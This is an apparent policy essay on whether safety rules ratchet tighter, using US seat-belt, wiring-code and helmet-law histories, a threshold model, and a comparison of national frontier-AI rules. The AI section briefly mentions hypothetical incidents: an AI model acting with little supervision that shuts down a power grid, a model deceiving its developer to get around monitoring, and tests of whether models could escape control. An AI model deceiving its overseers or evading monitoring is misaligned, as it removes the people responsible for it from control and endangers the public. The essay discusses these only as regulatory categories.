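| 1972 | It required passive restraints from August 1975, and allowed carmakers to use belts with an "ignition interlock" until then | Tighter |
| 1974 | Congress banned any requirement for interlocks, which stopped a car from starting until people buckled up | Looser |
| 1976 | Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspended the passive restraint rule, expecting the public to resist it | Looser |
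| 1977 | Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, brought it back for cars from the 1982 to 1984 model years | Tighter |
| 1981 | The department's road safety agency, NHTSA, rescinded it | Looser |

NHTSA had a serious argument for the 1981 decision. It had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars, but by then they planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could easily detach most of those belts permanently. The agency did not want to impose about $1 billion in costs for a device that people might disconnect.

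Insurance companies, which have to pay for injuries, sued to save the rule. The carmakers' association opposed them, although the industry had spent several years preparing to comply. So this case supports the idea that a rule's beneficiaries defend it, but not that the firms subject to it do.

The Supreme Court ruled against NHTSA. All nine justices faulted the agency for not considering a rule that required airbags, and five also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. Justice White wrote that an agency rescinding a rule must give a "reasoned analysis" beyond what it would need if it had never acted. The Department of Transportation then adopted a new passive restraint rule, which it phased in over four years from September 1986, according to a later Department of Justice brief.

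The decision makes removing a rule harder than declining to adopt it in the first place, but it does not make loosening a rule harder than tightening it. White stated explicitly that courts should apply the same test whichever way an agency moves, and that the law presumes against any unjustified change to current policy. An agency that wanted to tighten a lax rule would also have to explain the change.

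Nielson (2017), in *Sticky Regulations*, argues that these obstacles help agencies make believable promises because they slow down changes to rules. A company that needs ten years of steady returns to recover an investment in electric cars, for example, will hesitate to invest if the next administration can cancel the supporting rule within four years. Scholars disagree about how much the procedures delay agencies. The procedures also can't make a rule permanent, since the Supreme Court has held that an agency may change course if it has good reasons and believes the new policy is better.

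### A model with two thresholds

A simple model shows how these mechanisms combine. Let N be a rule's yearly benefit minus its yearly cost, as officials estimate them. Adopting a rule takes staff time and political effort, and so does repealing one, so officials act only if the gain is large enough:

- If there is no rule, they adopt one when N is greater than A, the adoption threshold.
- If there is a rule, they repeal it when N is less than −R, where R is the repeal threshold.

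Between −R and A they leave things as they are. Suppose that A is $10 million a year, R is $20 million, and a proposed wiring rule would cost $45 million:

| Situation | Estimated benefit | Cost | N | If there is no rule | If there is a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a fatal fire | 40 | 45 | −5 | Do nothing | Keep it |
| Just after the fire | 60 | 45 | +15 | Adopt it | Keep it |
| Ten years later | 40 | 45 | −5 | Do nothing | Keep it |
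| If the cost then rises | 40 | 65 | −25 | Do nothing | Repeal it |

Ten years after the fire, the estimates are the same as before it, and nobody would adopt the rule based on them. But the country already has the rule because of the fire. The rule wastes $5 million a year, and the country will keep it until the annual loss exceeds $20 million. A neighbouring country with the same wiring and no fire would still have no rule. Strictness can therefore be path dependent, as the choice between two technologies is in Arthur's model.

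The rule would survive even if repeal were no harder than adoption. With both thresholds at $10 million, a loss of $5 million is too small to prompt repeal. The thresholds also keep gaps in the rules, because a country without a rule would not adopt one whose benefits exceeded its costs by $5 million a year.

Thresholds alone therefore produce inertia in both directions. A ratchet also requires the estimates to jump up more often than down. Accidents raise them suddenly, while a year without a fire gets no news coverage that would lower them. The Incidental Economist's *Does Regulation Always Tighten?* quotes the economist Robin Hanson's argument that if disasters lead to stricter rules and long quiet periods never lead to looser ones, rules can only get stricter. Hanson added that people who think this way might as well tighten the rules now, since they will end up doing so anyway. The post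 replies that the argument is logical but doesn't fit the history well, because special interests keep working to weaken rules.

A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless officials renew it. In the example, officials would have to clear the adoption threshold again to renew a rule, so the wasteful rule would lapse, but so would a rule with a modest net benefit of $5 million.

### Arc-fault rules in American homes

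The National Electrical Code is a model wiring code that the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, revises every three years. It becomes law only where a state or city adopts it. *State Adoptions of the National Electrical Code* (2023), from the US National Association of Home Builders, tracks two of the code's best-known requirements.

A ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI) protects people from shocks. It compares the current going to an appliance with the current coming back, and cuts the power if less returns, since the rest may be passing through somebody's body. The code has included GFCIs since the 1960s. An arc-fault circuit interrupter (AFCI) is meant to prevent fires. It detects the irregular current that occurs when electricity jumps across damaged wiring, such as a cable with a staple driven too hard into it.

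The arc-fault requirements for homes grew in stages:

| Edition | Change |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Bedroom sockets need AFCI protection from January 2002 |
| 2002 | The rule extends to other bedroom outlets, such as lights |
| 2005 | A more sensitive type of AFCI becomes compulsory from January 2008 |
| 2008 | Living rooms, dining rooms, hallways, closets and similar areas join the list |
| 2014 | Kitchens and laundry areas join the list |
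| 2017, 2020 and 2023 | The list of rooms stays the same |

This history gives some support to each of the three claims. The rule became stricter. *Protecting Like It's 1999* (Ode, 2026) reports that the original devices needed a peak current of about 75 amps to react, while the newer type can react to 5 amps. The rule's scope also widened from bedrooms to most of the house, and the code added arc-fault protection without dropping ground-fault protection.

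The pause after 2014 is weak evidence against a ratchet. By then the rule covered most of the living space in a house, so there was little left to add. The 2023 edition also extended it to sleeping quarters in fire and police stations, according to a guide to the code from Leviton, which sells the devices and so has good reason to tell electricians about new places that need them.

The 2026 edition tightened some rules and relaxed others. The Minnesota summary lists over 90 changes, and none adds a room to the arc-fault list. The edition extends ground-fault protection to more powerful outdoor circuits, raising the limit from 50 to 60 amps, but lets heating and cooling equipment use a less sensitive kind of protection. It also relaxes the fire protection around some cables in small storage buildings.

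The clearest example of loosening is the exemption for welding. The 2023 edition exempted home welding outlets from the arc-fault rule only until January 2025. The 2026 edition removed that deadline and, according to Electrical Contractor's *Modernizing the Code's Structure*, extended the exemption to garages and outbuildings.

The national code sometimes loosens, but it still tends to tighten. The exemptions are narrow, and no edition has removed a room from the list, although some states have deleted parts of the rule when adopting the code.

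### The repeal of motorcycle helmet laws

Helmet laws are a much bigger problem for the ratchet thesis. In 1967 the US government told states to make all motorcyclists wear helmets, and states that refused could lose part of their federal highway money. Twenty-two states had such laws by the end of that year and 47 had them by July 1975, according to *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal in Arkansas and Texas* (Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, 2000).

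Motorcyclists' organisations argued that helmet laws violated their constitutional rights, and Congress ended the financial threat in 1976. Livingston, an NHTSA official, reported that by 1979, 27 states had repealed their laws or limited them to riders under 18. Louisiana later repealed its law in 1999 and restored it in 2004, while Nebraska recently loosened its law. As of April 2026, 17 states required helmets for all riders, 30 for some and three for none, according to the National Safety Council's *Motorcycle Helmets* (2026).

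States did not loosen these laws because helmets had turned out to be useless. IIHS's *All-rider motorcycle helmet laws* (2025), from a research institute that American insurers fund, collects studies of what happened to deaths when states changed their laws:

| State and year | Change in law | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1989 | Enacted | −12% |
| California, 1992 | Enacted | −38% |
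| Texas, 1997 | Repealed | +31% |
| Florida, 2000 | Repealed | +25% per registered motorcycle |
| Michigan, 2012 | Repealed | No change |

Some of these changes may reflect how many people were riding, and Michigan's result suggests that the effect isn't automatic. But the overall pattern is strong. IIHS estimates that lower helmet use in states without full laws led to more than 22,000 deaths from 1976 to 2022, about 11% of all motorcyclist deaths.

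Seat belt laws became stricter over much of the same period. *While states adopt seat belts laws, 29 still balk at motorcycle helmets* (Insurance Journal, 2006) reports that every state except New Hampshire required drivers to wear a belt by 2006, and it describes a "well-organized anti-helmet lobby". The mechanisms above explain much of the difference between belt and helmet laws. Riders notice a helmet law every time they ride, and they already had clubs that could campaign against it. When a rider without a helmet dies, people probably blame the rider more than the legislature. The State Farm decision applies only to agencies, so a state legislature can repeal its own law with an ordinary vote and no reasoned analysis.

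The ignition interlock failed for a similar reason, because drivers had to deal with it every time they started their cars. An arc-fault device also costs money, but it sits in an electrical panel and most buyers never think about it. Rules that annoy users every day may well be easier to repeal than rules that only raise a product's price.

Even so, most states kept a helmet requirement for young riders, so their laws are still stricter than they were in the early 1960s, much as Higgs would expect. But IIHS considers these partial laws practically impossible to enforce, so practice on the road has changed less than the law.

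### Cheaper devices and better knowledge

Safety rules can tighten over time without a ratchet. If safety devices become cheaper or more effective, a sensible regulator will require more of them. In the model, N would pass the adoption threshold because the rule's benefits had risen relative to its costs, even if there had been no accident and repeal were easy.

Arc-fault rules fit this explanation quite well. Ode says the code began with bedrooms because the technology had no record of use in real homes. Bedrooms also have flammable bedding and sleeping people who can't react quickly. The three-year delay gave manufacturers time to prepare, and the code required the more sensitive devices only after companies had developed them.

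A fall in the price of safety equipment can also justify extending a rule to rooms where fires are less common. ISHN's *AFCIs and the NEC* (2015) put the cost of the additional arc-fault protection at $140 to $350 per home, using figures from a foundation that supports the requirement. Home builders argued that the devices added significantly to the price of a house and did little for safety. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a $350 installation pays for itself by preventing one death for every 29,000 homes over its lifetime, without counting injuries or damage. At $140, one death prevented for every 71,000 homes would be enough.

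Better knowledge can't explain the whole pattern, however. States loosened their helmet laws as the evidence for helmets grew stronger. Where rules have tightened, regulators' responses to evidence against a rule can help distinguish learning from a ratchet. The welding exemption supports learning, because the code's committees dropped the AFCI requirement for welders, whose arcs would trip any such device. But this was an easy case, since the requirement would have made the welders unusable. It would be harder for the committees to take kitchens off the list if fire statistics showed that AFCIs did little good there.

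## How costs loosen safety rules

Several American states have dropped kitchens from the list of rooms that need arc-fault protection, which the national committees have never done. When a state adopts the National Electrical Code, it can leave out whatever its builders or residents find too expensive. The national committees also make concessions to cost, and one for electric ranges (cookers with an oven) lasted more than fifty years.

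### Grounding a range through its neutral wire

An American electric range takes two voltages from its split-phase supply, 240 volts for the heating elements and 120 volts for the clock and oven light. The 120-volt circuits run through the neutral wire, which carries current whenever the light is on. A separate ground wire connects the metal frame to earth and normally carries no current. If a live wire comes loose and touches the frame, a large current flows through the ground wire and trips the circuit breaker.

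In July 1942 an interim amendment to the code let installers connect the frame to the neutral instead, which saved copper for the war. This works while the neutral is intact. If it breaks between the range and the electrical panel, the frame becomes dangerous:

1. Current still enters the light or the clock from a live wire but can no longer return through the neutral.
2. The frame is connected to the range's end of the broken neutral, so its voltage rises towards 120 volts.
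3. Anyone who touches the frame and a grounded object, such as a metal tap, completes the circuit.
4. Perhaps a tenth of an amp flows through that person, which can kill but is far too little to trip a 40-amp breaker.

With a separate ground wire, the same break would merely put out the light.

The three-wire connection does have one advantage. Creighton, a member of an electricians' forum, pointed out that people notice a broken neutral and get it repaired because the clock and light stop working, while a broken ground wire goes unnoticed until somebody needs it. Cauldwell, an electrician, says in *Wiring Stoves and Dryers* that ranges and dryers have a good safety record, and that a person on an insulating floor would probably not feel a shock. But Cauldwell recommends rewiring an appliance that stands on bare concrete or where the floor may be wet.

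### Was the war the reason?

Electricians still argue about this. Dini's *History of Residential Wiring* dates the permission to the 1947 code and explains it by the post-war housing boom. Electricity companies were promoting electric cooking, and some upgraded the supply to older homes for free. The usual indoor cable didn't come in sizes large enough for a range. A heavier cable did, but its neutral was bare, so installers needed special permission to use it. Creighton also mentions that the companies wanted to sell more electricity.

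Others think the practice is older than the war. In *Range grounding*, bennie (2003) says that the 1940 code already allowed it and calls the copper shortage an "old tale". A similar post, *clarification and correction*, is by someone who had bought a copy of the 1940 edition and who may well be bennie.

The accounts are compatible if the 1940 code allowed the connection only in some cases. Creighton says the connection needed special permission before 1947. The 1942 amendment could then have allowed it generally to save copper, and the 1947 code could have kept it for the convenience of builders and electricity companies. According to the discussion *When was 2nd small appliance circuit added to NEC?*, wartime supplements waived some other requirements only "for the duration of the emergency".

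The war can't explain what happened later. The code extended the permission to clothes dryers in 1953, long after the emergency ended. In the 1970s and 1980s, the responsible committee refused to extend it to more types of cable but kept the original permission. Cauldwell says that electricians lobbied for years before the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) "finally relented" in 1996.

### How the exemption became locked in

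By then manufacturers had made millions of appliances with the frame connected to the neutral. The 1996 code required a fourth wire only for new circuits and let owners keep existing three-wire circuits indefinitely, because adding a wire usually means running a new cable through the walls.

A simple gateway lets the two systems coexist. An electrician can fit a range or dryer with either a three-pin or a four-pin cord, and connect or remove the metal strap between its frame and the neutral to match. People don't have to rewire the house when they buy a new dryer, but they also lose a reason to do so. It is also easy to make mistakes, and bennie describes people who change the cord or the socket and leave the frame with no ground connection, which is worse than either system.

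The code has since made the old circuits easier to keep. Under earlier editions, an existing three-wire circuit with a bare neutral had to start at the home's main panel. If the owner moved the main switch outdoors or added a backup generator, the old panel might no longer count as the main one, and the range would then need a new cable. jar546 reports in *NEC 250.140 Frames of Ranges and Clothes Dryers* that the 2023 edition lets the circuit stay if an installer insulates the exposed neutral.

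The repeal threshold in the previous section's model also applies to exemptions, so inertia protects an early loosening just as it protects an early tightening. Each year more buildings and products depend on an exemption, which makes ending it more expensive. The people it endangers don't know they are at risk, while every owner of an old range would know about a bill for rewiring.

### States that adopt only part of the code

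The home builders' association, NAHB, counted the states' arc-fault rules for new homes in January 2023:

| Where arc-fault protection was compulsory | States |
|---|---|
| All or nearly all the rooms on the national list | 33 |
| The same, without kitchens and laundries | 6 |
| Bedrooms only | 2 |
| No statewide requirement | 9 |

Only some of the gaps were deliberate. Alabama and Illinois left out kitchens because they still used the 2008 edition, which predates the kitchen requirement. Six of the nine states in the bottom row had no statewide electrical code for homes. But Indiana, Michigan and Utah had deleted the arc-fault requirement, and Idaho and Tennessee had cut it back to bedrooms. Massachusetts went further than the national code and required the protection on every circuit in a home.

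Georgia has since dropped kitchens and laundries, effective January 2026, according to Atlanta Home Builders' *Code Updates* (2025). That change alone would put 32 states in the top row and seven in the second. North Carolina planned in 2023 to move from the second row to the top. New editions take time to reach the states. Soon after the 2026 edition's release, no state had begun adopting it, according to the trade magazine EC&M's *Unpacking Key Revisions to the 2026 NEC*.

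Home buyers are too scattered to resist costly rules, as one would expect from Lee's argument, but builders are well placed to weaken them because they have a national association (NAHB) with branches in every state. NAHB's *Suggested Amendments to the 2023 National Electrical Code* (2023) provides twelve sets of ready-made amendments, with deletions marked and reasons given. It reports that 19 states had reduced their arc-fault requirements in some way.

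Organised opponents can also act before a rule takes effect. Claims Journal reported that North Carolina's code council voted unanimously in 2008 to start reconsidering its expansion of the arc-fault rule, a month before the expansion was due to take effect. The legislature had asked for a second look.

### Georgia's air conditioners

In August 2007 a 12-year-old jumped over a metal fence on to an air-conditioning unit with an electrical fault. The child touched the unit and the fence at the same time and died. DPNR's *2020 NEC Code Changes* (2022), a summary from the government of the US Virgin Islands, gives this death as the reason for a new rule in the 2020 National Electrical Code. The rule required outdoor equipment such as air conditioners to have ground-fault protection, which cuts the power when current leaks.

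After Georgia put the 2020 edition into force in January 2021, new air conditioners began shutting off because they tripped their ground-fault breakers. These breakers trip when between 4 and 6 milliamps leak from a circuit, but the safety standard for air conditioners allowed up to 10, so a unit could meet its own standard and still trip the breaker. Modern motors and power supplies made the problem worse because they leak small currents at high frequencies that the breakers' standard did not cover.

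NAHB's *HBA of Georgia Secures Emergency Relief from 2020 Electrical Code* reports that Georgia's home builders then lobbied for an amendment, using NAHB's suggested text, and that the codes committee voted unanimously to delete the outdoor rule. The deletion took effect in September 2021. In the meantime the state reminded local officials that they could go back to the 2017 provisions.

This was a reasonable response to an emergency, since air conditioning can save lives in a heatwave. NAHB argues that the breakers endangered more people than they protected, but it gives no count of deaths from breakers shutting off air conditioners, so its comparison of the two risks is a guess.

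### Do the devices justify their cost?

North Carolina's officials looked up retail prices before adopting the 2023 code. NC Building Code Council's *Fiscal Note for 2023 State Electrical Code* estimated these increases for a new house:

| Requirement | Ordinary part | Required part | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-fault breaker for a range | $16.97 | $119.32 | $102.35 |
| Ground-fault breaker for a dryer | $16.97 | $112.32 | $95.35 |
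| Surge protection for the house | None | $79.52 | $79.52 |

The changes whose cost the council could estimate came to $41.6 million for 2023, or about $650 per new house. The council didn't estimate the benefits, because it knew of no reliable data on the fires and shocks that the changes would have prevented, in North Carolina or nationally.

The safety case for ground-fault protection in general is strong. Dini reports that accidental electrocution was killing more than 1,100 Americans a year by 1970, and that the number halved within 25 years of the device's introduction, although electricity use more than doubled. Better appliances probably account for some of the decline, but even NAHB calls the devices an "unmitigated success". The code first covered the most dangerous places, such as swimming pools in 1968, outdoor sockets in 1973 and bathrooms in 1975, so there were fewer deaths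 left for each later extension to prevent.

Ranges and dryers were added to the list in 2020. EC&M's *Recent Rule Changes for GFCI Protection* connects the change to the electrocution of several children, including one in Oklahoma who had gone behind a dryer to fetch a pet. NEMA (2022), the trade association of electrical manufacturers, warned states against removing the new protection. Its members have a financial interest in the rule because they sell the breakers, though the deaths were real.

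The national death toll limits how much the range breaker could be worth. NEMA puts electrocutions involving consumer products at an average of 41 a year since 2011. The United States has about 140 million homes. If a breaker lasts 20 years, the number of homes per death over its lifetime is

140 million ÷ (41 × 20) ≈ 171,000.

If preventing a death is worth $10 million, preventing all of these deaths would be worth about $59 per home. The range breaker alone costs an extra $102. It would prevent only some of the deaths, because they involve everything from power drills to microwave ovens, according to *Electrocutions 2011 to 2020* from the CPSC, the federal agency for consumer product safety. The calculation leaves out injuries, and breakers may last longer or become cheaper. Still, the range rule looks like poor value for new houses at 2023 prices.

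New houses may also be the wrong target. NAHB says that the fatal accident behind the range rule involved an old range with no separate ground wire, a manufacturing fault and an installation error. It calls this accident the only evidence offered for the change, which seems inconsistent with EC&M's list of several deaths. If NAHB's description is right, the old exemption contributed to a death, and the committee responded with a stricter rule for new circuits, which already had a separate ground wire, while owners of old circuits could leave them as they were.

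### The evidence on fires

The evidence for arc-fault protection is weaker. According to NAHB, the committee relied on an estimate of 47,000 fires a year from household wiring and related equipment, while a later federal estimate for 2010–2012 was 9,600. Too few homes had the devices by then to explain the difference. If the later figure is right, the devices can prevent only about a fifth as many fires as their supporters first expected.

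NAHB also argues that if the devices worked, national fire statistics would show a steady decline, and they don't. This argument fails on NAHB's own evidence, a federal study from the 1980s in which 85% of electrical fires occurred in homes more than 20 years old. If the proportion is still similar, even perfect devices in every newer home would reduce the total by only 15%, and many of those homes have the devices only in bedrooms. A research foundation linked to the NFPA concluded in 2018 that there was no practical way to collect the necessary data. Nobody has shown that extending the rule reduced fires, but the national statistics couldn't have clearly shown a reduction even if there had been one.

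The age of the homes does support the builders' broader point. The U.S. Fire Administration also considers homes over 40 years old at greater risk, especially those with their original wiring. NAHB estimates that arc-fault protection adds $300 to $400 to the cost of a house, and says that some families who can't afford a new home will stay in an older, more dangerous one. A few hundred dollars will rarely decide whether a family moves, but many such rules together could slow the replacement of old houses. Exempting old buildings while tightening the rules for new ones makes this problem worse.

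### Five forms of loosening

The American cases include five ways to reduce what a safety rule requires in practice:

| Form | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Exemption** | The rule no longer covers some products or places | North Carolina planned to leave submersible well pumps out of the outdoor ground-fault rule |
| **Delay** | The rule takes effect later | The national code postponed the outdoor rule for air conditioners |
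| **Local deletion** | A state adopts the code without the rule | Michigan removed arc-fault protection from its code for houses |
| **Grandfathering** | What people built under the old rule can stay | Owners kept three-wire range circuits after 1996 |
| **Weak enforcement** | The text stays the same, but people ignore it | Cauldwell says that most installers wired ranges and dryers wrongly before 1996 |

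The range permission of 1942 began as an exemption and was grandfathered in 1996. People can also avoid a rule without breaking it. The 2020 code required ground-fault protection for a range socket within six feet of a sink, and NAHB's *Another Issue with the 2020 Electrical Code* (2021) relayed appliance makers' advice to put the socket farther from the sink. The 2023 edition required the protection for all electric ranges, wherever the socket was.

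Each form has a different outcome if nobody acts. A delay ends on a set date, so the stricter rule then takes effect by default. This is one reason to watch what legislators do as the deadlines in AI laws approach. Grandfathering fades as old equipment wears out, though wiring can last for generations. An exemption or a local deletion usually continues until somebody reverses it.

North Carolina's 2023 review provides some evidence of how often that happens. The state's advisory committee recommended renewing at least 18 of its changes to the previous code, most of which relaxed the national text. It recommended dropping four others, including an exemption for garage door openers and the deletion of the surge protection rule.

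### How an exemption can save a rule

An exemption weakens a rule, but it can also keep opponents from removing it entirely. When appliance makers asked to delay the range rule, they wrote that their aim was "not to eliminate" the protection (NFPA, 2021). They wanted time to align the product standard with the rule, so that people would no longer have to choose between an installation that complied and one that worked.

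The NFPA kept the outdoor rule nationally but exempted air conditioners and similar equipment until 1 September 2026. Georgia and North Carolina had deleted the entire rule from their versions of the 2020 code. For the 2023 edition, Georgia exempted only heating and cooling equipment, and North Carolina's committee recommended adopting the rule for everything except well pumps, with the national delay for air conditioners. These narrower exemptions covered the equipment that had caused the trouble and restored protection for the rest.

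The delay also gave engineers time to solve the problem. In 2023 NAHB thought it "highly unlikely" that air conditioners and breakers would be compatible by the deadline. But in August 2025 a technical panel published a test for a new kind of breaker. Hofkin, who works for UL Solutions, a company that tests and certifies electrical products, reports in *The Coordination Between Model Codes and Standards* that such breakers are now coming to market. Georgia, however, made its temporary exemption permanent in August 2025, so its builders don't have to use the new breakers for air conditioners.

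## How national AI rules differ and which differences would be costly to undo

National AI rules differ in what they cover, what they require and how severe the penalties are for violations. Governments had no common code to adopt when they began regulating AI, whereas American states that weaken the National Electrical Code all start from the same text. The rules are easiest to compare for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time.

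### Seven sets of rules for frontier models

Several laws identify frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times as high as one of 10²⁵.

| | What triggers the rule | What the company must do | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** (AI Act) | Any general-purpose model; heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations or if the EU's AI Office designates the model | Provide technical documents and a copyright policy; above the threshold, also evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents and secure it | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
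| **California** (SB 53) | Training above 10²⁶ operations; some duties only if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| **New York** (RAISE Act, signed in 2025, effective January 2027) | The same computation and revenue thresholds | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
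| **China** (generative AI measures and related rules) | Offering the public a service that could influence public opinion | Pass a security assessment, register the algorithm, control and label the output | The Cyberspace Administration, mostly before launch | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| **South Korea** (AI Basic Act) | 10²⁶ operations plus other criteria; separate duties for generative AI and "high-impact" uses | Manage risks throughout the model's life and report on this; tell users when they are dealing with AI | The Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000), with no fines in at least the first year |
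| **Japan** (AI Promotion Act) | No threshold | Cooperate with guidance and requests for information | The national government | No fine, but the government can publish what it finds |
| **UK** | No general AI law | Obey existing laws, such as those on data protection | Existing regulators; the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | Depends on the existing law |

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging a country by its best-known AI law. The United States, for instance, has no comprehensive federal AI law, but federal agencies regulate AI under their existing powers and states set many of the binding rules.

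The AI Act describes the duties for frontier models only broadly, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI supplies the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that any penalty must come from the Act itself. The 7% of turnover that the overview gives as the maximum fine for general-purpose models is actually the ceiling for banned practices such as social scoring. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act's main rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

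The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a fine of 3% of revenue is $600 million. That is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation and about 30,000 times South Korea's maximum fine.

### Similar duties, different scope

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks for frontier AI, including six US state bills and the EU code. Under all nine, developers are expected to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks.

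The frameworks differ more in which models and harms they cover. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By these estimates, the EU's heavier duties would apply to all of them and California's law only to the first three. California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, while one death can be a serious incident under the EU code.

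The training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations has outlasted the rule that made it prominent. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order. By the time President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, state legislators had begun copying the number, and it is now in the laws of California, New York and South Korea. Like 50 or 60 hertz for mains electricity, it was a reasonable round number that others found convenient to reuse.

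CSIS sees a possible "lock-in effect" among the states, because bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved closer to SB 53 once California settled on its final version. This is good evidence of path dependence but weaker evidence of lock-in, because legislators could still choose another number and developers would have little to rebuild if they did.

### Counting the differences

Digital Policy Alert (2024) compared eleven AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions. It found 74 different requirements, used 744 times in total. Only three appeared in every jurisdiction: data protection, non-discrimination and disclosure of technical documentation. More than a third appeared in only one or two jurisdictions.

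Fritz and Giardini, who oversee the tracker, put the number of requirements at 70 in their own article on the study. They find that rules diverge at three levels, and use China and the EU as an example:

| Level | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| **Priorities** | Over 30% of requirements concern fairness | 15% concern fairness and over 40% accountability |
| **Means of achieving fairness** | Non-discrimination, data protection and content moderation | Non-discrimination, data protection and human oversight |
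| **Details of non-discrimination** | Providers must prevent ethnically discriminatory output and price discrimination | The law bans social scoring, and providers of high-risk systems must guard against biased training data |

These counts show that governments regulate AI differently, but they don't measure how expensive the differences are. A company might meet a requirement unique to one country by adding a paragraph to a document, while two countries' versions of the same requirement could be impossible to combine. The study was also done when some governments, including South Korea's, had only proposed rules.

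Fritz and Giardini fear that companies will abandon whole markets, citing OpenAI leaving China in 2024 and Apple withholding AI features from Europe. Both are weak examples of harm from divergent AI rules, because Fritz and Giardini themselves attribute Apple's decision to competition law, and OpenAI left amid a wider technological rivalry between the United States and China.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that matter as markets or rule-makers but have no frontier developer of their own. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU the researchers found no binding duty on a developer to evaluate its model.

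About three-quarters of the binding instruments also lacked a definition of general-purpose AI. Most of these governments have therefore not yet made the choices that would be hard to reverse, and could adopt a shared definition without repealing one of their own.

### One model in three markets

Suppose a company with over $500 million in revenue trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and offers it as a public chatbot in the EU, California and China. It keeps a single safety file that describes its tests, safeguards and security, and it has signed the EU code.

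| Duty | Where it applies | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | EU, California | Use one file, and publish a redacted version |
| Test whether the model could help make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape control | EU, California | Use the same results |
| Protect the model's weights from theft | EU, California | Use the same measures |
| Use outside evaluators, with some exceptions | EU code | Reuse the results in California, which only asks whether there were any |
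| Assess large-scale manipulation | EU code | Add a chapter to the file |
| Summarise the training data and adopt a copyright policy | EU | Write separate documents |
| Report serious incidents | All three | Investigate once, but send separate reports |
| Test for forbidden content and register before launch | China | Do separate work |
| Label AI-generated content | EU, China and, under another law, California | Put several marks on the same image |
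| Keep forbidden political content out of the output | China | Run a separate version |

Documentation that satisfies the EU code already contains most of what California's SB 53 requires. China's security assessment is very different. The national standard for generative AI services calls for large sets of test questions on subjects ranging from discrimination to subversion of the state, and tests of whether a model helps with chemical weapons can't replace them.

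The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes content labelling as an area of notable convergence, although the details vary. China requires both a visible label and one hidden in the file's data. The EU requires a machine-readable mark and a disclosure for deepfakes, and a single image can carry all of these.

Incident-reporting rules can be compatible and still cause extra work. Suppose an AI model, acting with little human supervision, shuts down a European power grid and causes $2 billion in damage. The EU code gives its developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law, once in force, will allow 72 hours, with the same exception. A company that always meets the shortest deadline will meet the others too.

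The company still has to work out which incidents it must report in each place. A single death caused by the model may be reportable only in the EU. California's list includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Each list includes incidents that the other leaves out, so the company cannot simply follow the stricter law. Fritz and Giardini worry that staff will spend the hours after an accident on notifications instead of limiting the damage.

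### Where the rules contradict each other

China's 2023 measures require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and ban output that incites subversion of state power. In practice, a chatbot that gives a frank account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square will not get approval. A US executive order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy. A company therefore cannot honestly offer the same chatbot under both sets of rules.

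This contradiction is narrow because the American order covers only what the government buys. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires a chatbot to answer questions about Chinese history. A company could probably censor its chatbot everywhere and still comply with the law in all three markets, but it would lose American and European customers. It is more likely to build a separate version for China with extra filters and training.

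National security rules could create a harder contradiction. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for people who are not US citizens. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market to evaluate it. If the US issued an order like this after a model's release in Europe, the EU could require the developer to provide access while the US forbade it. Making a second version for Europe wouldn't help if the EU wanted to examine the original.

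Experts also disagree about whether companies will adapt their compliance to each country's AI safety rules, and Schwab and colleagues describe both positions. One view is that companies can easily do this because they can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents. Under the EU's data protection law, by contrast, they had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed data, and then had little reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU code affect the model itself, so applying them worldwide will be cheaper.

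Each view fits part of the three-market example. A developer can limit the copyright policy and training-data summary to Europe. Training that makes a model refuse to help with biological weapons is more likely to be in every version, because removing it would take work and make the product more dangerous. When developers keep a safety measure in every version, one jurisdiction's rule can spread without other governments adopting it.

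### Why Europe wrote its own standard

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, depend much more on technical standards than its rules for frontier models do. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for these standards, which their joint committee JTC 21 is drafting. The committee missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament.

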